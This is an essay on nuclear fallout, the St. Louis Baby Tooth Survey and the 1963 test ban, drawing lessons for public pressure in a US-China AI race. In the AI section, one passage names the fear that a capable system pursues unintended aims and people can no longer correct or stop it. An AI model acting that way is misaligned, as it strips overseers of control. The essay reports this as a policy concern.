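# Nuclear Fallout Protests, the 1963 Test Ban and Public Pressure in an AI Race

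## Fallout, the 1963 treaty and the comparison with AI

Nuclear fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later falls to the ground, near the site or as far away as the other side of the world. In the 1950s and early 1960s, most of it came from tests that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and later France carried out to learn whether their weapon designs worked and how powerful they were. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the first three countries between 1953 and 1958. Scientists found fallout in milk, bones and children's teeth, people in many countries protested, and in 1963 the same three countries agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. The episode is relevant to the debate over artificial intelligence because two hostile powers gave up part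 of a weapons competition while many people were demanding it.

### Tests and fallout

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. The fragments are radioactive, and one of them, strontium-90, lodges in bones and teeth because the body takes it up like calcium. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of hydrogen nuclei, which allows a far bigger blast. Fusion itself leaves little long-lived debris, but in many of the largest designs its neutrons split a further layer of uranium, so these bombs produced far more fission fragments than the bombs of 1945.

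How far the fragments travel depends largely on how high the cloud rises. After a small explosion, most of the debris stays in the lower atmosphere, and rain washes it out within days or weeks. A bomb of a megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT) or more pushes its cloud into the stratosphere, above the rain. Fine particles can remain there for a year or longer while winds spread them around the globe. They then sink and come down with rain, including on countries that have never tested a bomb. If a bomb goes off close to the ground, the fireball also sucks up soil or coral, and this heavier material falls within hours on whoever is downwind.

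An atmospheric test is an explosion in the open air, with the bomb on a tower, hung from a balloon or dropped from an aircraft. For an underground test, engineers seal the device in a deep shaft or tunnel and rely on the rock to hold the debris. Some underground tests have leaked, but they release far less radioactivity into the air. A government that moves its tests underground can therefore contaminate milk far less while it continues to improve its weapons. Its tests also become harder for other countries to monitor, because airborne debris reveals an atmospheric test at great distances, while an underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does.

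### From 1954 to the treaty

Most of the dates below come from Burr and Montford, who edited a collection of declassified American documents on the negotiations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 1954 (1 March local time) | The United States explodes Castle Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, in the Pacific; its fallout reaches the crew of a Japanese fishing boat |
| May 1955 | The Soviet Union proposes a test ban at the United Nations as part of a wider disarmament plan |
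| End of March 1958 | The Soviet Union announces that it will stop testing on its own |
| Summer 1958 | Scientists from both blocs meet in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests |
| 31 October 1958 | The three powers open test ban talks in Geneva; a moratorium, a temporary halt without a treaty, begins at about the same time |
| December 1958 | Scientists and citizens in St. Louis start the Baby Tooth Survey, which measures strontium-90 in children's shed teeth |
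| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing during the crisis over Berlin, and the United States follows underground |
| Spring 1962 | The United States resumes atmospheric tests |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis brings the two powers close to nuclear war |
| June 1963 | President Kennedy calls for a fresh effort on the test ban |
| 5 August 1963 | The three governments sign the treaty in Moscow |
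| 10 October 1963 | The treaty enters into force |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which many American writers call the Limited Test Ban Treaty, has only five articles (*Partial Test Ban Treaty*, 1963, full text hosted by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative). Article I bans each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Because the ban covers "any other nuclear explosion", a government cannot get around it by describing an open-air explosion as civil engineering, such as digging a harbour. A party also may not cause, encourage or take part in such explosions by anyone else.

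The treaty permits underground explosions as long as they do not cause radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state that conducts them. It does not limit their number or size, or restrict the making, storing or deployment of weapons. It also has no provision for inspectors, so each side watches the others with its own instruments. The treaty has unlimited duration, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

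The treaty's preamble names general disarmament as the "principal aim", followed by an end to all nuclear tests for all time and an end to the radioactive contamination of the human environment. The treaty itself came close to achieving only the last of these, and even then France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere.

### The AI race and the fear of catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available ones come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including Moonshot, are some months behind. The AI race is the contest between the United States and China to build such systems first and to gain the most from them economically and militarily. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, describes it as competition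 over inputs: computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. Government rhetoric has at times fit that description. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

Whether AI competition is an arms race depends partly on how the term is defined. In a review of the academic literature, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many prefer "technology race". Scholars do accept that such a race can include an arms race in military applications. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which investment in safety can sometimes raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.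 In that model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

Some people fear catastrophe from frontier AI for reasons well beyond competition between states. According to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a few companies are trying to build systems that outperform human reasoning, and many experts believe that such systems could threaten the survival of civilisation. One fear is misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Another is loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. In 2023 many AI experts signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most drastic response is a ban, such as the one in the first article of the draft treaty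 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which forbids parties to develop or seek to develop artificial superintelligence by any means.

Competition makes both fears worse, because a laboratory or a government that slows down may expect its rival to carry on. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that frontier laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design rules for them. In the nuclear case, governments owned the bombs and ordered the tests, so a protester in 1958 knew whom to pressure.

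### A chain of five steps

Attribution means establishing which activity caused a harm and who was responsible for that activity. Identifying the activity was fairly easy with fallout, because strontium-90 has practically no natural source, so any found in milk had come from nuclear explosions. Identifying the country responsible was harder, because debris from American, Soviet and British tests mixed in the stratosphere. Doctors could not trace a particular child's leukaemia to fallout.

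A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible to the public or to governments. Fallout fits this definition poorly because it was mainly a harm already under way. The Cuban missile crisis comes closer. Burr and Montford report that it renewed public concern about nuclear war and raised interest in a test ban on both sides. The 1963 treaty followed both fallout and the crisis, so it is difficult to say what either would have achieved alone. *Go Mobilize*, an essay that draws lessons for AI protest from the campaign against genetically modified crops, calls such moments "trigger events" and credits them with rapid shifts in European opinion. It leaves open whether AI will produce any.

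The proposed analogy between fallout and AI can be set out as a chain:

1. Someone measures a harm. Fallout has no taste or smell, so at the levels found in food nobody would have noticed it without instruments. *Collecting data on a global scale* (2024) describes three measuring programmes, one run by the US Atomic Energy Commission, one by the United Nations and one by the citizens and scientists of St. Louis. This step fails if nobody collects the data, or if the only body able to collect them is the one with something to hide.
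2. Investigators trace the harm to its source. They may fail because several causes produce the same effect, or because those responsible keep the evidence to themselves.
3. People feel it as personal. A figure for the average dose to a population moves few readers, whereas a measurement from their own child's tooth is another matter. Some serious harms never acquire a face.
4. The feeling turns into organised pressure, with groups, petitions, marches and politicians who see votes in it. Alarm can also fade or turn into resignation.
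5. Governments answer with an agreement that rivals can accept. Each side must gain more from mutual restraint than from going on, and must be able to see whether the other is cheating.

The nuclear case shows that the steps can fail separately. The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis and years after the protests had begun. The comprehensive ban, which would also have covered underground tests, had much of the same public concern behind it but broke down at the fifth step, over inspections on Soviet territory. An arrangement survived only for the kinds of test that each side could detect from outside.

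The chain is also a hypothesis about causes, and events can occur in this order without each causing the next. A History News Network article describes Kennedy as clearly influenced by the uproar over children, and quotes his warning in a July 1963 speech about "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". But the same sentence about his motives also states that he was already seeking a test ban. Burr and Montford name the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, above all China, as one of the central reasons. A politician may use a protest movement's language to win support for a treaty he wants for other reasons. The movement would still matter in that case, but less than it does in the simple version of the story.

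### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have become a small field of study. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that examine a nuclear case or theory to draw lessons for governing AI, and found 43. These fall into four areas.

The first group covers the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Toby Ord, for instance, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI laboratory cannot count on secrecy to win time for safety work. Others study the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A second group deals with strategy between rival powers. Its best-known idea may be "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",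 in which states could deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure needed for it.

The third area is international institutions and agreements. Writers often propose an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, but most who discuss the idea also doubt that the model would transfer well to AI. Much of the work in this area concerns verification, and several proposals focus on advanced chips because inspectors can count hardware more easily than they can examine software. The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, where nuclear power offers lessons on risk thresholds, liability and accident reporting.

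The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons faces substantial objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses almost everywhere. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and there is no shared view of its danger like the one after Hiroshima. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The National Institute for Public Policy goes further, calling it a category error to apply arms control's logic of counting and capping weapons to AI.

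Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. Nuclear history also supplies concepts for describing rivalry under extreme risk, and it shows that governments once seriously considered proposals that would normally look naive. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich questions the critics' claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line ran. States negotiated it, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. Her correction seems fair, but it does not make software any easier to inspect.

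The fallout protests are almost entirely missing from this literature as Hatz describes it. The review does not mention fallout, the movement against it or the 1963 treaty, and none of its four areas concerns what ordinary citizens did. The reviewed works that mention test bans focus on other subjects. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states detect forbidden explosions. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) only lists the 1963 treaty, in its nuclear chapter, as one of several efforts against proliferation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a more recent article, opens with the negotiations of early 1963 but uses them to discuss inspection and espionage.

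The neglect matters because the usual objections are mostly aimed at proposals to copy a nuclear institution or treaty, so they apply mainly to the fifth step of the chain. For example, the fact that AI is software is a reason to doubt that an agreement could be verified, but it has little bearing on whether parents would march. Two of the objections also apply to earlier steps. If private companies hold the evidence, measurement and attribution become harder, and if people disagree about what the danger is, a large movement may never form.

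## How fallout was traced into children's teeth

### From the bomb to the tooth

Strontium-90, one of the fission fragments in fallout, falls on fields with rain and snow. Grass takes it up, cows eat the grass, and some of the strontium passes into their milk. When children drink the milk, their bodies build a little of the strontium into growing bones and teeth. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet printed in about 1960 by the Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis, attributes about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet to milk.

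Strontium follows this route because it sits directly below calcium in the periodic table. Plants, cows and people absorb the two elements together and lay them down in the same minerals, but living tissue usually lets calcium through more easily. In a Finnish study of baby teeth, Rytomaa estimates that a cow screens out about 95 per cent of the strontium in its fodder. Milk therefore contains much less strontium per gram of calcium than cereals do, and a family that got its calcium from bread instead of milk would have taken in more strontium. But infants live mainly on milk, so milk was almost the only source of the strontium-90 in their teeth.

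Because strontium and calcium travel together, scientists reported strontium-90 in picocuries per gram of calcium. A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, the old unit of radioactivity, or about 2.2 atomic decays a minute.

The history of this contamination is hard to trace in bone. The body keeps dissolving and rebuilding bone, at up to 8 per cent a year in the vertebrae, so a skeleton mixes old and new strontium. Harold Rosenthal, who ran the tooth laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, explains in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that a finished tooth crown, by contrast, exchanges practically no mineral with the rest of the body. By his figures, 32 per cent of a baby incisor's crown forms before birth and the rest in infancy, while only 5 per cent of the second baby molar's crown forms before birth. An incisor that falls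 out at age six therefore still holds strontium from the months around the child's birth.

This dating method does not work for every substance. Froidevaux and Haldimann (2008), in *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth*, measured plutonium in Swiss baby teeth and found the highest levels in children born about ten years before plutonium fallout peaked. They concluded that the children had inhaled the plutonium shortly before losing the teeth, and that it had collected in the roots. Strontium-90, by contrast, crosses the placenta as calcium does, and its level in Swiss teeth rose and fell with the fallout in the children's birth years.

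Strontium-90 in teeth, as in milk, was evidence of fallout from bomb tests. The few reactors of the 1950s also produced it, but reactors normally keep most of it inside their fuel. Rosenthal describes the levels in St. Louis milk and teeth before 1950 as negligible.

### Project Sunshine and Kalckar's proposal

The Atomic Energy Commission developed American nuclear weapons and also spoke for the government on the safety of testing. It had measured strontium-90 in people well before anyone in St. Louis did, through Project Sunshine, a programme that began in secret in the early 1950s. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that the project collected more than 1,500 human samples, many of them from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) adds that the Commission did not ask American families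 for permission either, and that its early results showed higher concentrations in infants and children.

In November 1954 the head of the Commission's biology and medicine division told its advisers that strontium-90 in New York's milk had increased. By early 1955 its scientists had measured about 0.3 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the bones of stillborn babies, and its laboratories had tested a few batches of teeth. Some of the work became public, including a 1957 paper in *Science* on strontium-90 in human bone. But the programme depended on autopsies, so its samples were limited and uneven, and the Commission controlled them while also being responsible for the explosions.

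In August 1958 Herman Kalckar, a Danish biochemist working in the United States, suggested baby teeth as a much larger supply of samples. *An International Milk Teeth Radiation Census* (Kalckar, 1958) proposed that the public health agencies of every nation collect the teeth and measure their radioactivity, noting each child's age and the dates on which the teeth appeared and fell out. Children lose these teeth anyway, so collecting them requires no autopsy or operation. Kalckar was most interested in young children because they take up strontium more intensively than adults and are more sensitive to radiation. He tried to stay out of the political argument, opening with a disclaimer that he was not expressing "any opinion concerning atomic weapons test programmes" (quoted in the Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*, a history based on the survey's archives).

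In St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information took up the idea within months. Scientists and other residents had founded the group that spring to give the public facts about fallout and nuclear war. Its leaders included the biologist Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. The Missouri Encyclopedia counts 185 founding members, including 36 doctors and 93 women. The city had its own reason to worry, because when the US Public Health Service tested milk from five American cities, the St. Louis samples had the most strontium-90. Newspaper figures in The Appendix show the level rising by about a third between January and October 1959.

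The Committee's booklet presents the tooth survey as a response to a "striking lack of scientific information", whereas Alvarez and Mangano describe a deliberate effort to combine research with a movement against the arms race. Their account is probably closer to what several of the founders wanted, since Commoner had helped draft a scientists' petition against testing the year before. This political motive would be a reason to doubt the results if other laboratories had not later made similar measurements.

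### Collecting the teeth

The Baby Tooth Survey began in December 1958 under Louise Reiss, a physician with the city's health department. It had to collect teeth quickly because children born in 1951 or 1952, before the large hydrogen bomb tests, were about to lose their front teeth. Those teeth could serve as a baseline for all later measurements, but most families were throwing them away. Reiss aimed to collect 50,000 teeth a year.

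A professional research team could hardly have collected that many teeth. Volunteers, most of them women, distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. Church groups, scouts and the hosts of children's television programmes helped publicise the survey. In spring 1960 the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and the Committee received 10,000 teeth in a single month. Each child who sent a tooth got a badge that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Many of the children wrote to the Committee, some addressing the Tooth Fairy and at least one asking for the usual fifty cents. The parents' letters were more anxious. One passed on a doctor's mistaken advice that freezing milk would halve its strontium-90, when freezing removes none of it.

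The money came largely from the federal government. The Public Health Service approved a $197,454 grant for a laboratory at Washington University's dental school, and the Danforth Foundation and a local leukaemia charity also contributed. One federal agency was thus paying independent scientists to measure the effects of another agency's nuclear tests. The survey would have been much harder to run on donations alone.

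Every tooth went into a numbered envelope clipped to a card that gave the child's date of birth, where the family had lived and whether the child had drunk breast milk or formula. Volunteer dentists then recorded the type of tooth, the state of its root and any decay or fillings. The work was sometimes sloppy. One dentist complained of badly packed boxes with bent cards and upside-down teeth, and some sorting errors probably got through.

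The staff grouped the teeth by type, place, date of birth and how the child was fed. Technicians ground each group to powder, removed decay and fillings, and measured the strontium-90 and calcium. Isotopes Incorporated, a commercial laboratory in New Jersey, made the measurements for Reiss's first results. The university's laboratory opened in 1961 and shielded its radiation counter with steel from a First World War battleship. That steel was made before the nuclear age, so it was free of the contamination found in newer steel.

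Technicians had to combine many teeth for each reading. A shed incisor contains perhaps a twentieth to a tenth of a gram of calcium. At the levels of the early 1950s, about 0.2 picocuries per gram of calcium, roughly one or two strontium atoms would decay in it each hour. No counter of the time could have distinguished that from natural background radiation. Popular accounts often miss that parents therefore never received a figure for their own child. They learned the average for a group of children like theirs, and the results felt personal because the family had taken part. The laboratory destroyed the teeth it used.

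### What the laboratories found

The first scientific report, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961), appeared in *Science* in November 1961. It drew on 20,439 teeth that the survey had collected in 1959 and 1960. Reiss's main conclusions were that teeth can be used in place of bone, because teeth and bones that grow in the same surroundings take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, and that a city can collect teeth on a large scale. To check the comparison, she had also sent the laboratory bones and teeth from full-term stillborn babies.

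The result people remember is the rise over time. In the incisors of bottle-fed children, the average slightly more than tripled in three years, from 0.188 picocuries per gram of calcium for those born in the second half of 1951 to 0.588 for those born in the second half of 1954. Alvarez and Mangano report these values without margins of error. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the third decimal place is not reliable.

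Rosenthal and his colleagues continued the measurements. The following table combines their values for incisors with Reiss's. The last column gives the dates six and seven years after birth, when most children lose these teeth.

| Children born | Picocuries per gram of calcium | Measured by | Incisors usually shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1951 | 0.188 | Reiss | 1957–58 |
| Second half of 1954 | 0.588 | Reiss | 1960–61 |
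| 1956 | 2.19 ± 0.08 | Rosenthal | 1962–63 |
| 1957 | 2.79 ± 0.08 | Rosenthal | 1963–64 |
| 1958 | 3.46 ± 0.12 | Rosenthal | 1964–65 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 | Rosenthal | 1969–71 |

The second baby molars of children born at the peak averaged 14.6, more than the incisors, because almost all of the molar's crown forms after birth. Children usually keep these molars until they are ten or older. Rosenthal used decayed ones, presumably pulled early by dentists, which would explain how he had results so soon.

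His most useful finding was that a simple rule links teeth to milk. The strontium-90 level in a tooth crown is a constant, K, times the level in commercial milk at the time the crown formed:

K = X × 1.6 × 0.18 + Y × 1.0 × 0.8

X is the share of the crown that forms before birth and Y the share that forms afterwards. A pregnant woman's diet contained about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk did, and about 18 per cent of that level reached the foetus. A bottle-fed baby's diet was essentially all milk, and its body screened out much less of the strontium, so Rosenthal used 80 per cent instead of 18. For an incisor, with X at 0.32 and Y at 0.68, the sum is 0.09 + 0.54, or about 0.63. For a second molar it is 0.77, and Rosenthal's measurements fit both values.

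The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had chosen the 80 per cent as a compromise between estimates for younger and older infants. Still, the rule held both while contamination was rising and while it was falling, which would be hard to explain if most of the strontium had reached the children by some other route. The rule also implies that about six-sevenths of the strontium in a bottle-fed child's incisor came from what the child drank after birth. That fits poorly with Reiss's finding of no appreciable difference between breast-fed and bottle-fed children, since a nursing mother's body should have screened out much of the strontium. Perhaps the levels of the early 1950s were too low for a difference to show.

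Regional differences supported the same explanation. In incisors of children born in 1957, Rosenthal found 1.96 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in Toronto, 2.79 in St. Louis, and 3.43 in East Texas and New Orleans. These differences matched the Commission's own air samples. St. Louis therefore did not have the highest level in the country, despite the reputation of its milk. California's children had about half the St. Louis level. German children born between 1952 and 1954 had about as much strontium-90 in their teeth as St. Louis children of the same age, 0.45 on average, and two samples from Japan resembled those from California.

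Researchers abroad also collected teeth. *Strontium-90 in shed deciduous teeth collected in Denmark, the Faraoes and Greenland* (1968) covers some 10,000 teeth of children born between 1950 and 1958. Mangano lists further studies in Czechoslovakia, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Britain, and reports that all of them found strontium-90 rose sharply during the test years and fell sharply after the treaty. A local error or a biased laboratory in St. Louis could not have produced the same pattern in other countries.

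### The fifty-fold rise and the time lag

The best-known figure from the survey is a fifty-fold increase. Mangano and UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* both compare children born in 1963 with those born in 1950, while Medical Xpress (2009) gives 1964 instead of 1963. The figure probably comes from a paper Rosenthal published in 1969. Alvarez and Mangano cite that paper for a 20- to 80-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, and fifty is the midpoint of that range.

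The range is wide because the 1950 value was close to zero, so a small error in it changes the multiple greatly. The same problem affects every such figure. Dividing Rosenthal's peak of 10.6 by Reiss's value for late 1951 gives 56. Dividing Rosenthal's value for 1957 births by the same baseline gives about 15, yet Alvarez and Mangano, citing an earlier Rosenthal paper, report a sevenfold rise from 1951 to 1957. The absolute levels are more informative. Children born at the peak had about 10 picocuries per gram of calcium in their incisors, while children born before the large tests had a small fraction of one picocurie.

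The fifty-fold figure came too late to have led to the treaty, though popular accounts often place the two together as if it had. When the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, incisors shed at the usual age of six came from children born no later than roughly the summer of 1957. Some children lose a tooth at five, which extends the range by a year at most. Children born in 1963 began to lose their incisors in 1969, almost six years after the signing. A few of their teeth may have reached a laboratory earlier after an accident or an extraction, but far too few to calculate an average.

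Before the treaty was signed, scientists' evidence from teeth consisted of Reiss's threefold rise and the sevenfold rise that Rosenthal published in *Science* in April 1963. These substantial increases concerned children born from 1951 to 1957. The heaviest contamination came from the tests of 1961 and 1962, and no ordinary collection of shed teeth could have revealed it before the signing. Whether even the early results influenced Kennedy is a separate question.

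The Missouri Encyclopedia reports that in 1963 the survey announced a thirty-fold increase in children's strontium-90 uptake since 1951, which is hard to fit into this timetable. Thirty times Reiss's 1951 value is 5.6 picocuries per gram of calcium, well above what Rosenthal found in the incisors of children born in 1958. If the announcement was accurate, it must have been based on something other than shed incisors, perhaps milk or bone.

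Tissue from foetuses could shorten the wait. *Accumulation of Strontium-90 into Human Fetal Teeth and Bone*, by Rosenthal, Austin and colleagues, analysed jawbone and tooth buds from foetuses lost or aborted in the last three months of pregnancy in the St. Louis area between 1961 and 1966. Bone and tooth buds from the same foetus had nearly identical strontium-90 levels, which again supports the use of teeth as a substitute for bone. The average level peaked at about 6 picocuries per gram of calcium, roughly six months after the peak in milk. The researchers attribute the delay partly to calcium that the mother had stored in her bones earlier, and partly to cheese and powdered milk eaten months after production.

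Foetal samples showed strontium levels for the current year, while shed teeth lagged by six years. But the team's first report on the foetal samples, covering 1961 to 1963, did not appear until 1964. The quickest and simplest measurement came from milk, which health officials tested all the time. In June 1963, two months before the treaty, the monthly average in St. Louis reached 38 picocuries of strontium per gram of calcium, the highest that Rosenthal records. By 1967 it had fallen to about 9. In the summer of 1963, only milk could show how much strontium children were taking in at the time. Teeth confirmed that the strontium had entered children's bodies and provided a record going back to the years before the hydrogen bomb.

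### What the survey could not show about illness

The survey measured only exposure, so its results do not show whether any child became sick. There was reason for concern because strontium-90 gives off radiation next to the bone marrow, where blood cells form, but determining how much harm such small doses do requires other kinds of evidence. Rosenthal, writing after more than a decade of measurements, called the effects unknown.

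Yvonne Logan, who took over the survey in the early 1960s, later recalled that the organisers had planned to follow the children's health for ten to fifteen years. They could not do so because single teeth were difficult to test. Linking strontium to disease requires a value for each person, and the laboratory could produce only group averages. Collection ended in 1970 when the grants ended, by which time the Committee had received about 320,000 teeth.

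In 2001 staff at Washington University found a forgotten store of unused teeth, still in their envelopes with the cards attached. Early counts put them at 85,000 and later ones at about 100,000. The university gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a small research group directed by Joseph Mangano that mainly studies nuclear power plants. Mangano and Janette Sherman used some of the teeth in a comparison that newspapers reported in December 2010 and the pair published in 2011. They tested 20 incisors from men who had died of cancer by age 50, and 40 from men who had reached 50 with no major health problems. All the men were born between 1958 and 1960 and bottle-fed in St. Louis. The teeth of the men who had died contained more than twice as much strontium-90 as those of the healthy men, a statistically significant difference.

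There are several reasons for caution. Sixty teeth are very few for a study of cancer, which has many causes. The comparison group left out men with any serious illness, so the two groups probably differed in income, smoking and much else. In Rosenthal's data, the level rose by about a quarter from one birth year to the next in the late 1950s, so even slightly uneven matching of birth dates could shift the averages.

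The old measurement problem had also worsened. After 50 years, about 30 per cent of the original strontium-90 remains. An incisor from this period would produce something like ten decays an hour, so individual readings are very imprecise. This imprecision tends to blur a real difference, but with so few teeth it can also help produce a false one. Mangano himself wrote in 2011 that the work was "not yet conclusive". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faulted the group's related claims about teeth from children living near reactors. No other team has repeated the comparison.

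The surviving teeth are now part of a larger project at Harvard. Wittner and Mangano (2021), in *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, write that Harvard is studying early exposure to toxic metals and later neurological disease, while Mangano's group studies strontium-90. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health estimates in its *St. Louis Baby Tooth Study* newsletter that the teeth came from about 35,000 donors. More than 5,000 of them have joined the study, filling in health questionnaires and taking tests of memory and thinking. About 1,000 randomly chosen participants may also give blood and toenail clippings, and the school says in its answers to participants' questions that researchers may test these people's baby teeth as well.

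The project's cancer results so far concern radioactive waste rather than fallout. In *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared 4,209 donors by how close they had lived to a St. Louis creek polluted by waste from wartime uranium processing. For cancers that radiation in childhood is known to promote, the odds were 1.85 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.81) among those who had lived within a kilometre of the creek as among those more than 20 kilometres away. The study used distance as a proxy for exposure because, as of July 2025, the team had no measurements of radioactive substances in the participants' teeth. The results therefore provide no evidence for or against harm from fallout.

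Strontium readings from individual donors would be an advance, but they would not easily settle the matter. Within one city, the date of birth largely determined how much strontium-90 a child absorbed, and it also determines the person's age today, which strongly affects cancer risk. The researchers would have to compare people of almost the same age whose levels differed for other reasons, such as how much milk they drank. The living donors were between 55 and 77 when they enrolled, so the group also excludes anyone who had died of cancer before then, including the 20 men in Mangano and Sherman's cancer group.

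## The dispute over how dangerous fallout was

By the late 1950s, laboratories could measure strontium-90 in milk and teeth down to fractions of a picocurie. But no doctor could tell whether fallout had caused a particular cancer, because cancers caused by radiation look like other cancers and usually appear years or decades after the exposure. Scientists had to estimate the harm, and their answers depended on what they assumed about the effects of doses too small to study directly.

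### Small risks and large populations

Most of these calculations use the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and no dose is safe. The evidence for this relationship comes from people who received much larger doses than those from distant fallout. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the National Cancer Institute explain in American Scientist (2006) that most knowledge of radiation's late effects comes from survivors who were within three kilometres of the explosions at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers estimate the risk in such groups and scale it down in proportion to the smaller doses.

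The sievert is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological damage. A standard estimate of the risk is 5 per cent per sievert, which means that a dose of one sievert raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by five percentage points. The National Research Council, which reviewed the US government's fallout estimates in 2003, points out that this figure already treats doses spread over time as half as harmful as sudden ones. The number of extra deaths is then:

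people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960. Suppose that fallout gave each of them an average of one millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) over a lifetime, roughly what natural sources outside the body deliver in a year:

180,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 9,000 deaths

The result depends only on the collective dose, here 180,000 person-sieverts, so it would be the same if a tenth of the population had received ten millisieverts each and everyone else nothing.

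About 20 per cent of Americans die of cancer, so some 36 million of these 180 million people would die of it even without fallout. Fallout would add 9,000 deaths, or one for every 4,000 of those, and raise each person's risk from 20 per cent to 20.005 per cent. Smoking, diet and medical treatment change cancer rates far more than that. A 1 per cent change in the number of cancer deaths from other causes would be 360,000 deaths, forty times the number from fallout. Fallout also reached everyone, so researchers had no unexposed population for comparison, and nobody could have identified which people it had killed.

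If the body fully repairs the damage from doses as low as a millisievert, fallout at those doses caused no deaths. The National Research Council acknowledges that no available data could confirm or refute the linear assumption at such doses. There was even less evidence in the 1950s, and scientists who disagreed about whether there was a threshold could draw opposite conclusions from the same measurements.

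### The case for continued testing

Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1953 to 1958. Burr and Montford describe him as a fervent supporter of testing who played down the fallout problem. Like senior Pentagon officials, he believed that the United States needed the tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in weapons technology. The Commission denied that atmospheric tests were harming anyone's health.

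Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, argued publicly that fallout posed little danger. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* recounts how he and Albert Latter wrote in *Life* magazine and in a 1958 book that a watch with a luminous dial could expose its wearer to far more radiation than fallout did. They also compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. As claims about the risk to one person, these comparisons are compatible with the linear model, which puts each American's added risk of dying at one in 20,000 in the worked example. But Teller and Latter also suggested, without good evidence, that small doses might be harmless or even helpful.

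Some official reassurances were much worse. Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Commission, claimed that fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard. Even if fallout at the time had given each person only 0.01 millisieverts, 15,000 times as much would be 150 millisieverts, about the dose from eight to ten whole-body CT scans.

On 20 February 1958 Teller debated the chemist Linus Pauling on KQED, a San Francisco television station. Teller argued that nobody had proved fallout dangerous, and that any harm it did was slight compared with a nuclear war, which testing helped to deter. The philosopher Sidney Hook argued similarly, calling the effects of fallout part of "the tragic costs of freedom". The deterrence argument is harder to answer than the one about watches, because someone can accept all 9,000 deaths and still hold it. But it holds only if atmospheric tests made war less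 likely than underground tests, or no tests, would have.

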